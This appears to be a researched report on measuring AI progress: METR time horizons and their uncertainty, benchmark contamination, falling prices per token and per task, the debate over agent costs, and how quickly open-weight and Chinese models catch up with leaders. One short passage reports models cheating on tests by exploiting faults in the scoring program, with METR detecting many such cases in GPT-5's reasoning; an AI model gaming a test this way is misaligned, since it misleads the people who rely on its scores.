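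METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The growth rate is more stable because an error that doubles all the human times also doubles every horizon, which leaves the rate unchanged. But the doubling time could also be wrong if the error grows with task length, for example because METR recruited stronger engineers for its hardest tasks.

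Long tasks are scarce, which makes the time horizons of the newest models especially uncertain. METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, and the number that take humans at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 still ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate falls to 50%. METR also had to use an expert's estimate of the human time for 29% of the tasks, and Cotra says such estimates are more common for long tasks.

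Adding long tasks is expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. To assess Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) had to rely mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. METR judged the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". This judgment is useful but much less precise than a time horizon.

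### Test scores and real work

A model may have seen a test's answers in training, which is called contamination and raises its score without improving its ability. A model that would otherwise score 50% scores 60% if it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions. In the earlier example with a = 0.2, that adds two points to its apparent ability, equivalent to about seven weeks of progress at the current rate. Constant contamination would raise all the scores without changing the trend, but contamination that grew over time would look like faster progress. Testing models on questions written after their training ended would reveal much of the problem.

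Models can also cheat during a test by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. If nobody notices, the measured success rate will be too high. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating.

Training towards the tests can produce real skill, so it is harder to classify as an error. Developers have concentrated on mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. ECI and METR's tasks draw heavily on the same fields, so their agreement is weaker evidence of general progress than it looks. Rein accepts that, because of this focus, the results may overstate ability in other fields. But he argues that if the training methods are general, companies may find it fairly easy to extend them to other work.

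The evidence so far from other kinds of work is less favourable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's new tests of judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In other fields, the time a task takes people may also be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies of video understanding and of a broad range of economically useful tasks in which human completion time predicted AI success poorly.

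Within software and research, the gap between tests and ordinary work also appears to be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from ECI scores, and some of the tasks staff gave the models may have been impossible. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. If that continues, METR's doubling time will overstate how fast AI is becoming useful in everyday research, even if it is right for METR's own tasks.

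## Prices and the cost of completing tasks

METR's time horizons measure how long a task a model can finish, but not what the attempt costs. A model that can do a day's work is of little use to an employer if it costs more than the worker. Prices could also help outsiders track compute, because much of what customers pay goes towards running chips. But people use "the price of AI" for several different quantities, and some can fall while others rise in the same year.

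### Four measures of cost

AI companies list a price per token, usually quoted per million tokens. Claude Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, ten times as much as Anthropic's weaker Haiku 4.5, according to *Commodifying Thinking*.

The price at fixed performance is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score. It can fall even if no company changes its price list, because a new model may reach the same score with fewer tokens.

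The cost per completed task includes the money spent on failed attempts. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines a version of this cost as the expected cost of one correct solution. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost is c/p, so 20-cent attempts that succeed half the time cost 40 cents per correct solution. The paper also counts hiring a human expert as a way to get a solution, so a model lowers the cost of a task only if it is cheaper than the expert.

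The cost of the hardest task now possible is what a customer pays for the most difficult work the best model can do. The hardest task changes every year, so this cost can rise even while every older task gets cheaper.

Suppose a company pays for 1,000 attempts a month at fixing software bugs, each on a different bug. A year later it switches to a newer model, which the company can set to reason at length or briefly.

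| | First year | Second year, long reasoning | Second year, short reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 100,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.20 | $0.50 | $0.04 |
| Bugs fixed | 500 | 800 | 500 |
| Monthly bill | $200 | $500 | $40 |
| Cost per fixed bug | $0.40 | $0.63 | $0.08 |

The price per token halves, but with long reasoning the company uses five times as many tokens, so its bill is 2.5 times the first year's and each fixed bug costs 56% more. With short reasoning, it could have fixed 500 bugs, as many as in the first year, for a fifth of the first year's bill. Long reasoning fixes 300 more bugs than short reasoning for an extra $460, or about $1.53 each. Some of those may be bugs that no model could fix a year earlier at any price.

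The list prices of real models are misleading in the same way. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task, including competition maths and coding. In the March 2026 version of their study, the model with the lower list price cost more in total in 21.8% of pairwise comparisons, and in the worst case 28 times more. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22% more across all the tasks, which implies that it used roughly five and a half times as many tokens.

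Comparing price lists can also make AI seem to be getting more expensive when the cost of completing a task has fallen. In the FrontierMath comparison described earlier, GPT-5.2 reached o4-mini's score with about a ninth of the tokens. Epoch AI puts its cost at about a third of o4-mini's, so each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much.

### The cheapest way to reach a fixed score

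*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report written with Luke Emberson for Epoch AI, estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, based on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, about 8% of the original price remains after a year (0.53⁴), which is a fall of about 13×.

A single model can get different scores at different costs, depending on how long users let it reason. Roodman and Emberson therefore looked for the cheapest way to reach each score across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Suppose the target is 75%. A large model scores 78% for 2 cents a question, and a small one scores 60% for 0.1 cents with short reasoning or 76% for 0.8 cents with long reasoning. The cheapest option is the small model with long reasoning. If a new small model then scores 75% for 0.2 cents,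 the price of reaching the target falls from 0.8 to 0.2 cents on the day of its release, although no existing model has become cheaper.

The most striking price drop is on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. According to a summary of *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. The summary dates o3 to 31 January 2025, when OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini, so the o3 figures may be for that model. At a dollar per million tokens, $0.0004 buys only 400 tokens, so Luna's tokens must be very cheap, its answers very short, or both.

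A 725-fold drop in 18 months is about 80× a year, far faster than the 13× average. Roodman and Bye report that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, at 66% a quarter, or 75× a year. Two years later, they fall 32% a quarter, or 4.7× a year. They suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors match it. The rate also varies by subject, with prices falling 16× to 19× a year for mathematics and 7× to 10× for game-based puzzles. Because the 13× figure averages over new and old abilities, it is a poor forecast for any particular one.

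Other estimates vary widely. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell 9× to 900× a year, depending on the level of performance, and 40× a year for GPT-4's level on PhD-level science questions. That analysis used prices per token, so it ignored the extra tokens that reasoning models use. In February 2026 Epoch AI acknowledged this weakness and gave a very rough estimate of 5× to 10× a year instead. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post from August 2026, calculates a 30× fall in one year from measured costs per task. For the coding benchmark WeirdML, one estimate is that the cost of a given score halves every two months, or falls 64× a year. In all of these estimates, the price of a fixed score falls at least 5× a year.

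They also share the weakness of measuring performance with benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. A small model that matches an older large one on GPQA may not match it in ordinary work, so the price of equally good work has probably fallen more slowly than benchmark-based prices suggest. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's post, a reader named Mira adds that finished work also requires retries, programs to check the output and a person who signs off, and expects the full cost to fall much more slowly than 13× a year.

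### An index of token prices

Economists who measure inflation have long had to deal with products that improve while their price stays the same. Zhu (2026) applies their methods to AI in *The Price of Intelligence*, combining 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 models with a capability scale that Zhu fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores.

One method, the matched-model index, tracks the price of each model from month to month and averages the changes. It leaves out most of the improvement, because better models usually arrive as new products. Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens all year and a much better one comes out at the same price. The index shows no change, even though $5 now buys a million tokens from a much better model.

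A hedonic index corrects for this with a regression:

log(price) = a + b × capability + month effect

Here b measures how much price rises with capability at any one time, and the month effect measures how the price of a given capability changes over time. If a new model costs $5 and an equally good one would previously have cost $10, the hedonic index, which tracks price at constant quality, falls by half.

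Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell by about 7% a year. The hedonic index, which adjusts for quality, fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year, so the whole quality-adjusted fall came from companies selling better models at similar prices.

The fall was also uneven. February and September 2025 together account for half of it. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data in February, and two small versions of GPT-5 entered in September. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, although the uncertainty is wide enough that it could have fallen or risen moderately.

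These figures come from Zhu's November 2026 revision and replace earlier ones that may still be quoted. The August version gave a quality-adjusted fall of 0.73 a year and a matched-model fall of 0.10. But Zhu had taken the August 2026 prices from live web pages and all earlier prices from archived pages. The median price change was zero for the 203 models with prices in both July and August, so the index had dropped in August because the source changed. Zhu now ends the series in July.

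The revision also withdraws the August version's result on the price per completed task, because the data can't show whether that price rose or fell. Zhu estimated the price by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The token counts came from one measurement in the summer of 2026, and Zhu applied them to every earlier month. The estimated price rose under some methods and fell under others, and every interval for the change included zero.

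### What the contamination check changed

Zhu also tested whether models had seen benchmark answers in training. The capability scale depends on ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. On six of the nine that Zhu could test, models from different years scored differently at the same estimated capability. Leaked answers would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between generations of models.

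Zhu then rebuilt the scale without those six benchmarks. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. The estimated fall in prices changed much more, by an amount that depended on how Zhu treated errors in the capability scores:

| Treatment of errors in capability | Yearly fall with all ten benchmarks | Yearly fall without the six |
|---|---|---|
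| Method Zhu chose in advance | 40% | 29% |
| Standard statistical correction | 53% | 30% |
| Capability scores taken as exact | 59% | 32% |

The average gain in capability stayed about the same, but b, the extra price that went with extra capability, fell by about half in the last two rows. The same improvement in models therefore went with a smaller increase in price. With the method Zhu chose in advance, neither this change nor the 29% fall itself can be distinguished from zero.

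The check also matters for other price estimates, because any price at constant quality depends on a measure of quality. If small new models have seen more of the test answers than older large models had, Epoch AI's 13× estimate is also too high. Zhu's results can't show by how much, because the two studies use benchmark scores differently.

### How both estimates can hold

A fall of 40% a year is a factor of only 1.7. The estimates look contradictory until one compares what each of them prices.

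| Estimate | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | a token from the same model | 1.07× |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | a token at constant capability, averaged over all listed models | 1.7× |
| Zhu, cheapest capable model | the cheapest token from any model above a fixed high level | 2.3× |
| Roodman | the cheapest answer at a fixed score | 13× |

Looking at the cheapest model instead of the average one explains only a small part of the gap, since the price of the cheapest token from a highly capable model fell just 2.3× a year (plausible range 1.2× to 4.3×).

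Much of the rest could come from using fewer tokens per answer. If token prices on Roodman's benchmarks also fell 2.3× a year, the tokens needed per answer would have to fall about 5.7× a year to account for the 13×. That is plausible, since the tokens needed to reach a fixed score on FrontierMath fell almost ninefold in eight months. Zhu's index can't include this saving because it tracks the price per token, not per answer.

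The measured price decline also depends on which models are included. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu's quality-adjusted price fell about 7× a year, or about 22× with more weight on popular models. Both figures are very uncertain and cover a single marketplace, but they suggest that prices fell much faster for the models customers use than for the full list, which includes many models that hardly anyone buys.

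The studies also cover different periods. Roodman's begins in 2023, while more than a third of Zhu's window falls in 2026, when the token index was flat. The two results are therefore compatible, but nobody has confirmed the 13× figure with independent data. Epoch AI's study over the same months found 87 models that were the cheapest way to reach some score, and Zhu's data on tokens per task cover only 14 of them. A proper test would measure every model's token use on the same tasks each month.

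### Whether agents are becoming too expensive

Prices for old abilities can fall while costs at the frontier rise. Ord's December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* raises the possibility that time horizons have grown partly because METR allows more spending on newer models. If so, the horizons would show what is possible at any price rather than what a company can afford.

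Ord measures an agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of completing a task at the model's 50% time horizon divided by the length of that horizon. If that task takes a person two hours and the agent completes it for $20, the hourly cost is $10, even if the agent finishes in ten minutes.

METR published a chart for GPT-5 and several earlier models that plotted time horizon against the money available for each task. Every model's curve rises and then flattens. On each curve, Ord marked the point where the model is cheapest per hour and a second point near the plateau, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. At their cheapest, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for o3, compared with about $120 an hour for the software engineers in the chart.

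Costs near the limit were much higher. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its plateau, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. That is roughly $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one, or about 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord sees moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical use of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend.

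Ord points out problems with the chart. METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the price of o1, an unusually expensive model, so the true costs could be several times lower. The chart also covered few models, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes Ord's conclusion in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. It argues that a higher cost per task is not evidence of unsustainable spending, since longer tasks also cost more when people do them. If one model does an hour's work for $3 and its successor does ten hours' work for $30, both cost 2.5% of the engineer's wage for the same work. Ord's conclusion would be supported by a series of models that do better only when their cost rises as a fraction of the human cost. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was not of that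 kind, but allows for exceptions, such as some of the advances behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* makes the same case. A more detailed analysis on the organisation's blog tests it with METR's records of individual attempts, multiplying the tokens in each attempt by the model's price and dividing by METR's estimate of what a person would cost. For tasks close to a model's 50% horizon, successful attempts by recent frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person, and this ratio had not risen as horizons grew. The analysis also counted a success only if it cost less than a set fraction of the human cost, with limits from a quarter down to a thirty-second. Horizons still doubled about every three months under these limits, nearly as fast as with no limit.

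The two sides get very different costs for the same model. In the attempt records, GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. On METR's chart, it needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of that length. The budget is higher because the 50% horizon depends on results at every task length. To reach 1.6 hours, GPT-5 also has to solve some four-hour tasks, and the budget has to cover them. Ord divides that budget by 1.6 hours, although most tasks of that length cost far less. According to the analysis, this makes models look 9 to 64 times as expensive as their typical successes.

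The attempt records are better evidence of affordability because they show how many tokens models actually used. However, METR recorded only total tokens, so the cost estimates assume an equal split between input and output tokens. Successful attempts also probably involve the cheaper tasks at any given length. Including failed attempts noticeably raised the median cost for o1-preview, o1 and o3, but not for most other models.

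Even allowing for failures, the inference bill looks small compared with the cost of supervision. At a 50% success rate, an employer pays for two attempts per completed task, which together cost 6% as much as human labor if failures cost as much as successes. If an engineer spends a tenth of the time the task would normally take checking each attempt, checking adds another 20%, more than three times the cost of the AI. Agents could therefore be uneconomical for work that is hard to check, even if their tokens were free.

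Ord's curves still show that a given model gains little from extra money near its limit. This can be true of every model while each new one does more for the same fraction of a person's wage.

### The dispute in late 2026

Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. At $120 an hour, a person would cost $3,240 for a 27-hour task. An agent would cost about $97 at 3% of that, but as much as the person at the hourly rate Ord found for GPT-5 near its limit. The 3% comes from models with much shorter horizons, so it may no longer hold. At Claude Fable's list price, $97 buys about 1.9 million output tokens if none of it is spent on the text the model has to read, which could be tight for several days' work.

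By one estimate, the cost of running the best models on benchmarks has grown by 3× to 18× a year, even though tokens have generally become cheaper. That supports Ord's concern about spending but doesn't settle the dispute, because newer benchmarks also contain longer and harder problems. METR could settle much of the dispute by publishing the cost of each attempt by the 2026 models it tested, alongside the cost of having people do the same tasks.

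Even if Ord is right about the first models to reach a new ability, the high cost may be temporary. Epoch AI points out that Ord's analysis includes only models that were state of the art at release, so it doesn't show how cheap the same ability becomes later. If an agent first costs ten times as much as a person for a task and its price falls 13× a year, the two cost the same after about eleven months. At the 4.7× rate for older abilities, this takes about a year and a half. Epoch AI thinks the decline may eventually slow, because a model probably needs to be a certain minimum size to be a good general agent.

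### What prices reveal about compute

The cost of a successful answer depends on several factors:

price per success = tokens per attempt × operations per token × cost per operation × markup ÷ success rate

The compute an answer takes depends only on the number of tokens, the operations per token and the success rate. The price can also fall because chips get cheaper or because companies accept lower profits.

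Cheaper hardware explains about 16% of the 13× fall, measured in logarithms, based on the earlier estimate that a dollar buys about 1.49 times as much chip performance each year. Raw performance understates the gain for inference, though, because the world's inference capacity grew about 1.8 times as much as its raw compute in the latest year. If buyers got that improvement at no extra cost, hardware's share would be nearly 40%.

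Software accounts for much of the rest. Epoch AI mentions several ways to reduce the work needed to produce each token, such as compressing the stored record of the text so far. Companies have also trained models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. These changes reduce the compute needed for a given answer.

Distillation also reduces the compute per answer, though the small model's price need not include the cost of training the larger one. More training compute can also lower the price, by reducing the number of tokens a model needs per answer. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on a test of reasoning about long documents. Those trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations needed about ten times as many tokens to reach a given score as those trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. Newer methods may explain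 part of the difference, but if the larger training runs helped, the price per answer fell partly because developers used more training compute.

Changes in profit margins can change prices a lot without any technical progress. If a company keeps 80% of the price of a new model as profit, an answer that costs it 1 cent sells for 5 cents. When competition cuts the margin to 30%, the price drops to about 1.4 cents, a 3.5-fold fall. Shrinking margins could explain part of the very fast early decline that Roodman and Bye found, and also why it slows. Nils Lehr, another reader of their post, notes that some prices may instead be below cost, because investors have covered large losses at AI companies. Adding those losses back to prices would make the fall less steep.

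Open-weight models allow a check that doesn't rely on prices, because anyone can count their active parameters and tokens. By the 2N rule for inference, a model with 70 billion active parameters that takes 10,000 tokens to answer uses 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. If a later model with 3.3 billion active parameters gives equally good answers in 5,000 tokens, it uses 3.3 × 10¹³, or about 42 times less. Repeating this calculation every few months for the open models that reach a fixed score with the least compute would show how fast that compute is falling.

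Outsiders can only estimate these quantities for closed models, but the best ones clearly remain expensive to run. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents at once on Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. An agent on the stronger model therefore needs about 30 to 60 times as much hardware. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) reports that mid-tier models offer 90% of the capability of the best models for a sixth of the cost.

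A 13-fold fall in the price of last year's level of ability is weak evidence of how much compute the next level will need. Customers can spend the savings on longer reasoning, harder tasks or more tasks, and the 25-fold growth in token volume in Martindale's headline suggests that they do. The largest training runs and the total compute behind AI services could keep growing even if the price of a fixed score continued to fall at the present rate.

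## How quickly competitors match the leaders

Competition may be why prices fall fastest just after a new ability appears. How quickly competitors match a new model is also evidence of how much compute matters, because most of them have much less of it than the leaders. The catch-up lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability level and a follower reaching it.

### Measuring the lag

On a chart of capability against date, the lag is the horizontal distance between the leader's curve and the follower's. Capability can be measured by one benchmark or by an index such as ECI. If a follower's best model scores 7 ECI points below the frontier, and the frontier rises 14 points a year, the lag is six months, the time the frontier took to rise those 7 points.

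Frontier scores rise in steps, which makes the lag harder to measure exactly. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. That falls between GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 that November. The lag was therefore between 5 and 8.4 months, and interpolating gives nearly seven. Kimi's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval almost 11 points wide, equal to about nine months of progress. Some of that error affects all models alike, though, and cancels when they are compared.

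To avoid relying on one release, Epoch AI averaged the lag of open-weight models over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the latest date on which the best model available was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, or six months when Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher. The six-month figure fits the frontier's trend better, because the average gap was 8 points, which takes nearly seven months to gain at 14 points a year.

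A follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases a new model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Lag measured at release is therefore shorter than the average lag. If a company matches a two-month-old frontier every four months, its lag grows from two months to six between releases and averages four.

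All of these figures are backward-looking lags. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes them from the forward-looking lag, the time a follower will need to reach today's frontier. The two can differ a lot after a sudden jump. Raschka used the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI 趋势* describes as an item-response estimate of general capability, like ECI. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 323. Closed models took 84 days to get from Ergo's score to Kimi's, a gain of 14 points. At that pace, Kimi would need about six months to gain the 31 points needed to match Fable 5.2, twice its backward-looking lag.

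### Current lags

| Follower and leader | Measure and date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models | ECI, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Open-weight and closed models | Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Open-weight and closed models | cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese and US companies | ECI, average since 2023, data to December 2025 | 7 months, range 4 to 14 |
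| Chinese and US companies | US government tests, May 2026 | about 8 months |
| Chinese and US companies | ECI, Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Meta and the leading companies | ECI, April 2026 | 2 to 4 months |
| Models for one consumer chip and the frontier | ECI, February 2026 | about 10 months |

The open-weight lag shows no clear trend. In October 2025 Epoch AI put it at three months and about 7 ECI points. The later gap of 8 points has a 90% interval of 7 to 11, so it may not have widened. Raschka's figures for the lag at release also go up and down: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo, the best US open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December 2026, which put it about three months behind the best Chinese one. Mistral's Large 4 must have been at least 93 days behind on 3 December,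 because Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models. Large 4 performs about as well on coding as the Chinese model GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind in cyber skills, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Chinese companies have moved closer to the US leaders since 2023, but it is less clear that they are still gaining. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) reported that the US lead had shrunk from more than a year to less than three months, while Epoch AI put the average lag at seven months. The debate resumed in July 2026, when Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 in front-end coding. scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The US and Chinese trend lines on ECI were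 about six months apart and did not converge. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of tests, K3 was only about a month and a half behind, and the trend lines, when extended, met in late 2027. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so estimates of the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag largely cover the same models.

A small gap in test scores can mean a long lag. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7% gap between the top US and Chinese models. On the invented easy test described earlier, models scoring 98% and 99.8% were ten points of ability apart, or almost nine months of progress at the current rate.

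Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) give a measure of how far second-tier US companies lag the leaders. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April 2026. OpenAI's best model had reached 154.2 in December, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 155.3 in February. xAI's Grok 4 scored about the same in July 2025 as OpenAI's o3 had less than three months earlier. These comparisons are too few to show a trend, and the order of companies changes. Google led on ECI in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by July scaling01 ranked it behind Chinese companies on the Intelligence Index.

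Models that run on home computers lag further behind. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. A newer example is Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Epoch AI lists with 35 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter it takes up about 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card. It scored 144.9 in February 2026, a level o3 had passed ten months earlier. That ten-month lag is within the range found in 2025, so there is little sign of change.

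### The lag that a compute gap predicts

About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has landed in the US and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Smuggling probably doesn't change this much. Stewart reports that China counted $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in the 15 months to June 2025, while Malaysia counted only $0.6 billion leaving for China. At the reported $80,000 to $150,000 each, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 21,000 to 40,000 servers. With eight chips in each, that is at most 320,000 chips, compared with very roughly 2 million H100-equivalents for China's tenth of the world total at the end of 2025. Because chips are counted where they land, China's share also excludes any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

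Suppose a follower has a tenth of the compute that the leader used to train a model. If the follower's compute stays fixed, its software has to become ten times as efficient to match that model. This takes about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3) at the older estimate of 3× a year for software progress, and one year at Ho's 10×. A shorter lag would mean that the follower's software improves faster than estimated, or that the follower copies the leader's methods or distils its models.

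But followers add chips too. If the follower's compute grows by a factor of g a year and its software by a factor of s, then

lag = log 10 / (log g + log s)

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3 in December 2024 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ to train V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's training compute therefore grew about 2.3× a year, less than half the 5× annual trend for frontier models.

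| Software progress per year | Lag if follower's compute is fixed | Lag if it grows 2.3× a year | Lag if it grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| 10× | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months |

The measured Chinese lags of four to eight months are shorter than most of these. However, a lag of seven or eight months can be explained without distillation if software improves 10× a year. If it improves only 3× a year, followers must be borrowing something. The calculation also assumes that the follower's software starts out as good as the leader's, which is already a kind of catching up.

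Comparing two actual models avoids guessing at national totals. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's compute at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 6.8 times V4 Pro's. Matching GPT-5 with that much less compute after eight and a half months requires software progress of about 15× a year. That rate depends heavily on the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch AI marks as speculative. If the true figure were half as large, the rate would be under 6×. The same calculation for Grok 4 gives an absurd result, as Grok 4 did in the earlier comparison with GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 beat Grok 4's ECI score less than seven months later with about a ninetieth of the compute, which would be progress of some 3,000× a year.

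### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

The best-known case of fast catch-up is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. OpenAI had released the full version of o1 only 46 days earlier. Epoch AI wrote at the time that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, and many people took this to mean that a small company could match the leader almost immediately with very little compute.

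The lag was probably longer than 46 days. R1 scored 139.3 on ECI, between o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and which scored 136.6, and the full o1, which Epoch AI puts at 142.7. Interpolating between those releases puts R1 about three months behind. Raschka's figure of 130 days goes back to 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. By either measure, R1 matched OpenAI's early reasoning models but not the finished o1. But Cloutier and three colleagues at SemiAnalysis write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work".

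Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations to train, including 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3, the model it was built on. With roughly a fifth more compute than V3, DeepSeek gained about six ECI points, or five months of frontier progress at the present rate. RL was still a small part of training for both DeepSeek and OpenAI, so expanding it took little additional compute. R1 used about a fifth of the compute estimated for GPT-4, but OpenAI has not published a figure for o1, the model DeepSeek was trying to match, so outsiders don't know how much less compute R1 took than o1.

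OpenAI said soon afterwards that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' output. DeepSeek denied copying o1's reasoning but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained answers from OpenAI's models. Wholesale copying would have been difficult because OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning. R1 is therefore good evidence that a new training method can spread within months, but much weaker evidence that compute had stopped mattering, since V3 was already a large model by the standards of the time.

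### Distillation by followers

A follower can train its model on the answers of a stronger, closed model. It can also have the stronger model grade the follower's model's answers, which scaling01 counts as distillation too. Estimates of the follower's compute leave out this help from the leader.

Anthropic has traced several distillation campaigns to Chinese companies, but scaling01 notes that nobody knows how much they helped. Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index since about August to October 2025. Distillation could explain this, but so could training aimed at the kinds of task the index contains, or knowing from the leader's example what is possible.

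Events in the autumn of 2026 offered a rough test of whether Chinese companies depend on distillation. According to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), these companies went more than two months without a notable flagship model after Anthropic and others tightened their defences against distillation. Some observers concluded that the companies had depended on it. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which 佘 treats as a counterexample. Moonshot credits K3's gains to original changes in the model's design.

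K3.1 Pro doesn't settle the question, because it has the same base as K3, as Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot could also have kept using any answers it had collected before the defences went up. The release does show that the company could still improve its model afterwards. Moonshot attributes much of the improvement to substantially more RL compute, which would make K3.1 Pro a case of a follower catching up partly by adding compute.

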